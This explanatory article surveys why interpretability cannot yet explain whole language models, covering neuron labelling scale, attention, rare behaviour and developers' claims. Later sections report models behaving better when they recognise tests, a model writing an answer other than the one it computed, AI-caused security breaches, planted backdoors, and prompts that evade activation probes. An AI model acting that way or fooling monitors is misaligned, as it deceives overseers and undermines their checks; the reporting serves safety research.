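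Most of the model's activity lies outside the workspace, since the J-lens directions active at any one time explain at most about 10% of the stream's variance. When Gurnee and colleagues isolated Claude's representation of a single concept, typically only 6–7% of it lay along J-lens directions. Yet that part was responsible for most of what Claude could report. When they asked Claude to think of something and then replaced that part with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation instead.

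The rest of the stream handles much routine processing. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-lens directions, Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions that need a silent intermediate step fell almost to zero at the highest suppression setting. The sparse autoencoder features outside the workspace mostly concerned syntax and other routine matters.

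Gurnee and colleagues tested the output vectors of single neurons in the same way as the J-lens directions. Unlike those directions, the neurons' vectors drew about as strong a response from the next MLP block as random directions did. Each vector was tested without the rest of the stream, so a neuron could have a larger effect in context. But the result suggests that many neurons have to write to the stream together before a concept reaches the rest of the model.

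## Why developers cannot yet explain a whole model

By Cammarata's count, researchers can now give most neurons in a language model a sensible label. A full explanation would also let a developer work out why the model gave a particular answer and predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. The number of neurons used to look like the main obstacle, but AI has made labelling them much easier, and the remaining problems are ones that labels don't solve.

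### The work of labelling, and what AI changes

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. If one person spent ten minutes labeling each neuron, the work would take about 76,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work. The largest model in the same family would take about 540 years.

AI agents can share this work, and Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write their descriptions. If an agent also needs ten minutes per neuron, 10,000 agents running at once would finish the 8B model in under eight hours. On November 9, 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced publicly available data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the site's community. One person would need nearly 700 years to label that many neurons by hand. Even if each community explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have no community explanation.

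But Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons, and the same 10,000 agents would need about 200 years to spend ten minutes on each pair. The model has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ groups of three neurons.

Most neurons hardly affect each other, so researchers don't need to study every pair. They can find the strong connections by calculating the dot products of an earlier neuron's output vector w with a later neuron's vectors g and u. A single modern AI chip could do this for every pair in the model in under a minute. But a strong connection matters only if both neurons are active on the same input, and other neurons may cancel its effect. Researchers therefore still have to find out which of these connections the model uses, and for what.

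### Behaviour that depends on combinations

Two correct labels can leave out the rule that connects them. Imagine a chatbot in which neuron A fires when someone asks how to pick a lock, and neuron B fires when the user is a locksmith. A later neuron computes ReLU(A − B) and makes the model refuse:

| A (lock picking) | B (locksmith) | ReLU(A − B) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
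| 0 | 1 | 0 | answers |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | answers |

Someone who knew only the labels of neurons A and B couldn't tell whether the model answers locksmiths. The later neuron's label might be "refusal", but that doesn't help either, because the rule is in that neuron's weights, which subtract B from A. Writing out every case is easy with two neurons, but twenty neurons that can each be on or off have about a million combinations.

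Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over several units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. The evidence that single neurons have roles doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on groups of neurons. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers this an open question.

The groups are also large. By inneratom-ai's count, the biggest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. A person reading one neuron description every five seconds would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read them all. An AI model could read the list and write a summary, but researchers would then have to check the summary by intervening on many neurons at once, which backups and compensation make difficult. Attribution graphs shorten the list, but the researchers who developed them found them satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts.

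### Attention is missing from neuron labels

Neurons work on one token position at a time, so their labels can't explain how information reached that position. That is the job of attention, which accounts for about 1.3 billion of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. Each layer has 32 attention heads, for a total of 1,024. At each position, a head divides its attention among the current token and the earlier ones according to

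share of token j = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ), with sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √128

where q is a vector that the head computes at the current position, kⱼ is one that it computes at position j, and 128 is the length of both. In "Anna told Ben that he had won", a head at "he" might give Ben a score of 3 and Anna a score of 1. If the other scores are negligible, Ben gets 88% of the attention and Anna 12%. The head then copies information about Ben to the position of "he", where a neuron for Ben may fire.

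The label "Ben" would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose Ben over Anna. For that, researchers have to explain why q matched one vector better than the other, and each of these vectors depends on what earlier layers added at its position. On a prompt of a thousand tokens, each head calculates about 500,000 attention shares. All the heads together calculate about 512 million, slightly more than the number of neuron activations on the same prompt.

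Researchers now have better tools for explaining models. In June 2026, Neuronpedia let people explore more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Models have far fewer heads than neurons, so labelling the heads takes much less work. But a head could attend from pronouns to names for several reasons, and a picture of where it attends doesn't show which reason is correct.

### Descriptions tested on familiar text

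Even a very large sample of text can miss rare behaviour. If something never happens in n random samples, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in n. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons against a collection of 10 billion tokens. A response that never appears in such a collection could still occur up to about 3 times in every 10 billion tokens of similar text, or 300 times a day in a service that handles a trillion tokens a day.

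The calculation assumes that users write text similar to the collection. People trying to get around a model's safeguards deliberately write text unlike it, so the jailbreak tests that testingthewaters proposed would be especially informative.

testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard for any explanation of a model's behaviour, which is that it should be more informative than just reading the prompt. If a prompt mentions Denver, nobody needs a neuron's description to guess that the model will use what it knows about Colorado. A harder case is a randomly generated puzzle world, where the model sees a list of recent observations and has to predict the next one. The rules of that world aren't in any training text, so the model has to work them out from the prompt. Labels for topics would be of little use here, and researchers would need to know how the model finds and applies the rules.

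Agents could run such tests on millions of neurons, but the results would still depend on people or other agents thinking of the right kinds of text, and the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the leading companies' own models because, as testingthewaters points out, their architectures aren't public.

### Concepts without a name

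Automated labelling produces descriptions in words, but a model may use concepts that people have no words for. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models will need new words to talk about each other's concepts. To show that this could work, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both words taught the model concepts that people already had, and it is harder to teach people a concept that only the model has.

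Kim and other researchers tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented ideas absent from human games, and kept the ideas that another network could learn from examples. Grandmasters then studied puzzle positions that illustrated each idea, without verbal explanation. *Media Monitor*, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the grandmasters got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested they understood some of the reasoning behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to judge how much.

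So people can sometimes understand a concept that has no name. But this method was slow, and it taught only a few ideas to some of the best players in the world, in a game with clear rules and ready-made puzzles. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't follow, and he hopes other AI tools will break them down into manageable pieces.

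### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone with a model's weights could in principle work through its calculations by hand. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one per second would need about 250 years to finish, and would then have a complete and exact record of how the model produced that token.

A record of every step in a model's calculation would be a poor explanation of the model. It doesn't separate the steps that mattered from those that made no difference, and it covers only one prompt. If someone changed a word of that prompt, the whole calculation would have to be run again. A useful explanation must be much shorter than the calculation and still correctly predict what the model will do with prompts nobody has run.

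In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that when a character in a video game says a line, someone wrote the code that makes it happen. Programmers of ordinary software can usually find such code and say what it is for. Training a model, which Amodei compares to growing a plant, leaves no such code to consult.

The Information reports that OpenAI staff scrambled in the summer of 2026 to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They had the models and all their weights, but OpenAI's leaders still turned to Goodfire for help.

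### What developers say and do

In his essay, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that when a model summarizes a financial document, its makers do not know precisely why it chose certain words or made a mistake. He says Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and suggests that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures imply that Anthropic had found about 3% of the concepts, but this is only a rough guess, because many of the features never fired in tests and others may each represent only part of a concept. He also expects a single model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced a small number by hand.

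In the essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. Detecting problems is less demanding than explaining a whole model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain works. In an early trial, one team at Anthropic planted a hidden flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

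Anthropic has since used internal evidence in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognizing artificial test scenarios. The model then behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on noticing the test. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes an investigation of a training problem in which the model worked out one answer to a maths question and then wrote down another. Each case concerns a specific suspicion about one behaviour. Both show that internal evidence can reveal things that are hard to learn from a model's answers alone, but they are far from explaining the whole model.

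On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Transluce and Goodfire have both published research on interpreting neurons. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules on publication and conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules matter for Goodfire because OpenAI had recently explored buying the company.

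### Less than 0.01%

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the lowest estimate of what researchers know. In a response to Cammarata's essay, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* reports the figure without saying what it is a percentage of.

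The 0.01% figure more plausibly refers to connections than to neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons, so 0.01% would be 10 million, and nobody has examined nearly that many closely. The figure can hardly refer to neurons, because 0.01% of them would be 46, and researchers have good evidence about the roles of more than that.

The unit could also be a whole behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour depends on a number of parts, that researchers understand each part with a probability of 90%, and that they can explain the behaviour only if they understand every part. With n parts, the chance that they can explain it is

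0.9ⁿ

Suppose each part of a model has an independent 90% chance of being understood, and researchers can explain a behaviour only if they understand every part involved. They could then explain about 35% of behaviours that involve 10 parts, but just under 0.01% of those that involve 88. These assumptions are harsh, since an explanation can often survive a few gaps and the same poorly understood neuron may affect many behaviours. But 88 parts isn't many, since Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution when they traced a single question about a state capital.

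ARC's research suggests why someone there might choose a strict standard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an attempt to calculate, from a model's internal structure, how likely the model is to fail catastrophically. This matters most for failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion, a test with a million random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Even a perfect list of neuron labels doesn't provide the probability of failure. Winer gives a personal view, and Hilton may have had something else in mind.

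Cammarata's claim and Hilton's are therefore compatible, because Cammarata's is about how many parts have a clear job and Hilton's is apparently about how much of the whole anyone understands. Neither number is precise, and Hilton's is best read as "almost nothing". The objection that the public got the wrong impression seems fair, given that one enthusiastic reader called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata has agreed that some people took the claims too far, and said that the news has limits and is not a full solution. In the essay, he describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

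Africa (2026) writes in *David Africa's Shortform* that layers Cammarata restricted to very few neurons stayed interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that were already there. This evidence bears on whole models, but Africa calls the most optimistic reading, that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

### Whether partial understanding is enough

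Some researchers doubt that a complete explanation is the right goal. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, favours those that suit its skills, and judges its progress by experiment. On this view, a simple probe that catches dangerous requests is worth more than a detailed account of a circuit that has no practical use.

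The case for this approach is strong when developers have a specific question. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviour by comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning, without needing to understand the whole model. Their test cases included backdoors and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. They also included subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by another model.

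Partial tools can also support each other. If ordinary testing catches 80% of dangerous models and an internal check catches half of the rest, only 10% get through. This works only if the two checks tend to miss different models. Internal checks are attractive because they may catch a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, which could pass any number of ordinary tests.

Developers have trouble showing that something is absent from a model. If a probe for deception detects nothing, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way the probe didn't learn. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Attackers can also exploit these gaps. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a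 model produce harmful text without triggering probes on its activations. They could often reduce the share of attacks that a probe caught from 100% to zero, while about 90% of the attacks still worked.

Some uses also require an explanation of the decision itself. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so an opaque model may be unusable. A monitor that catches most bad decisions doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned down the loan.

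ARC hopes to avoid the problem of absence by estimating the risk of failure directly. In the process Winer describes, researchers would watch a model during training and record structure as it forms. They would use that record to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail on a given range of inputs, without needing to have seen a single failure. They would then train the model to lower the estimate. But an estimate that overlooked one route to failure could be dangerous, since training might lower the estimate and leave that route open. Winer presents the process as a hope and lists the methods ARC would still have to develop.
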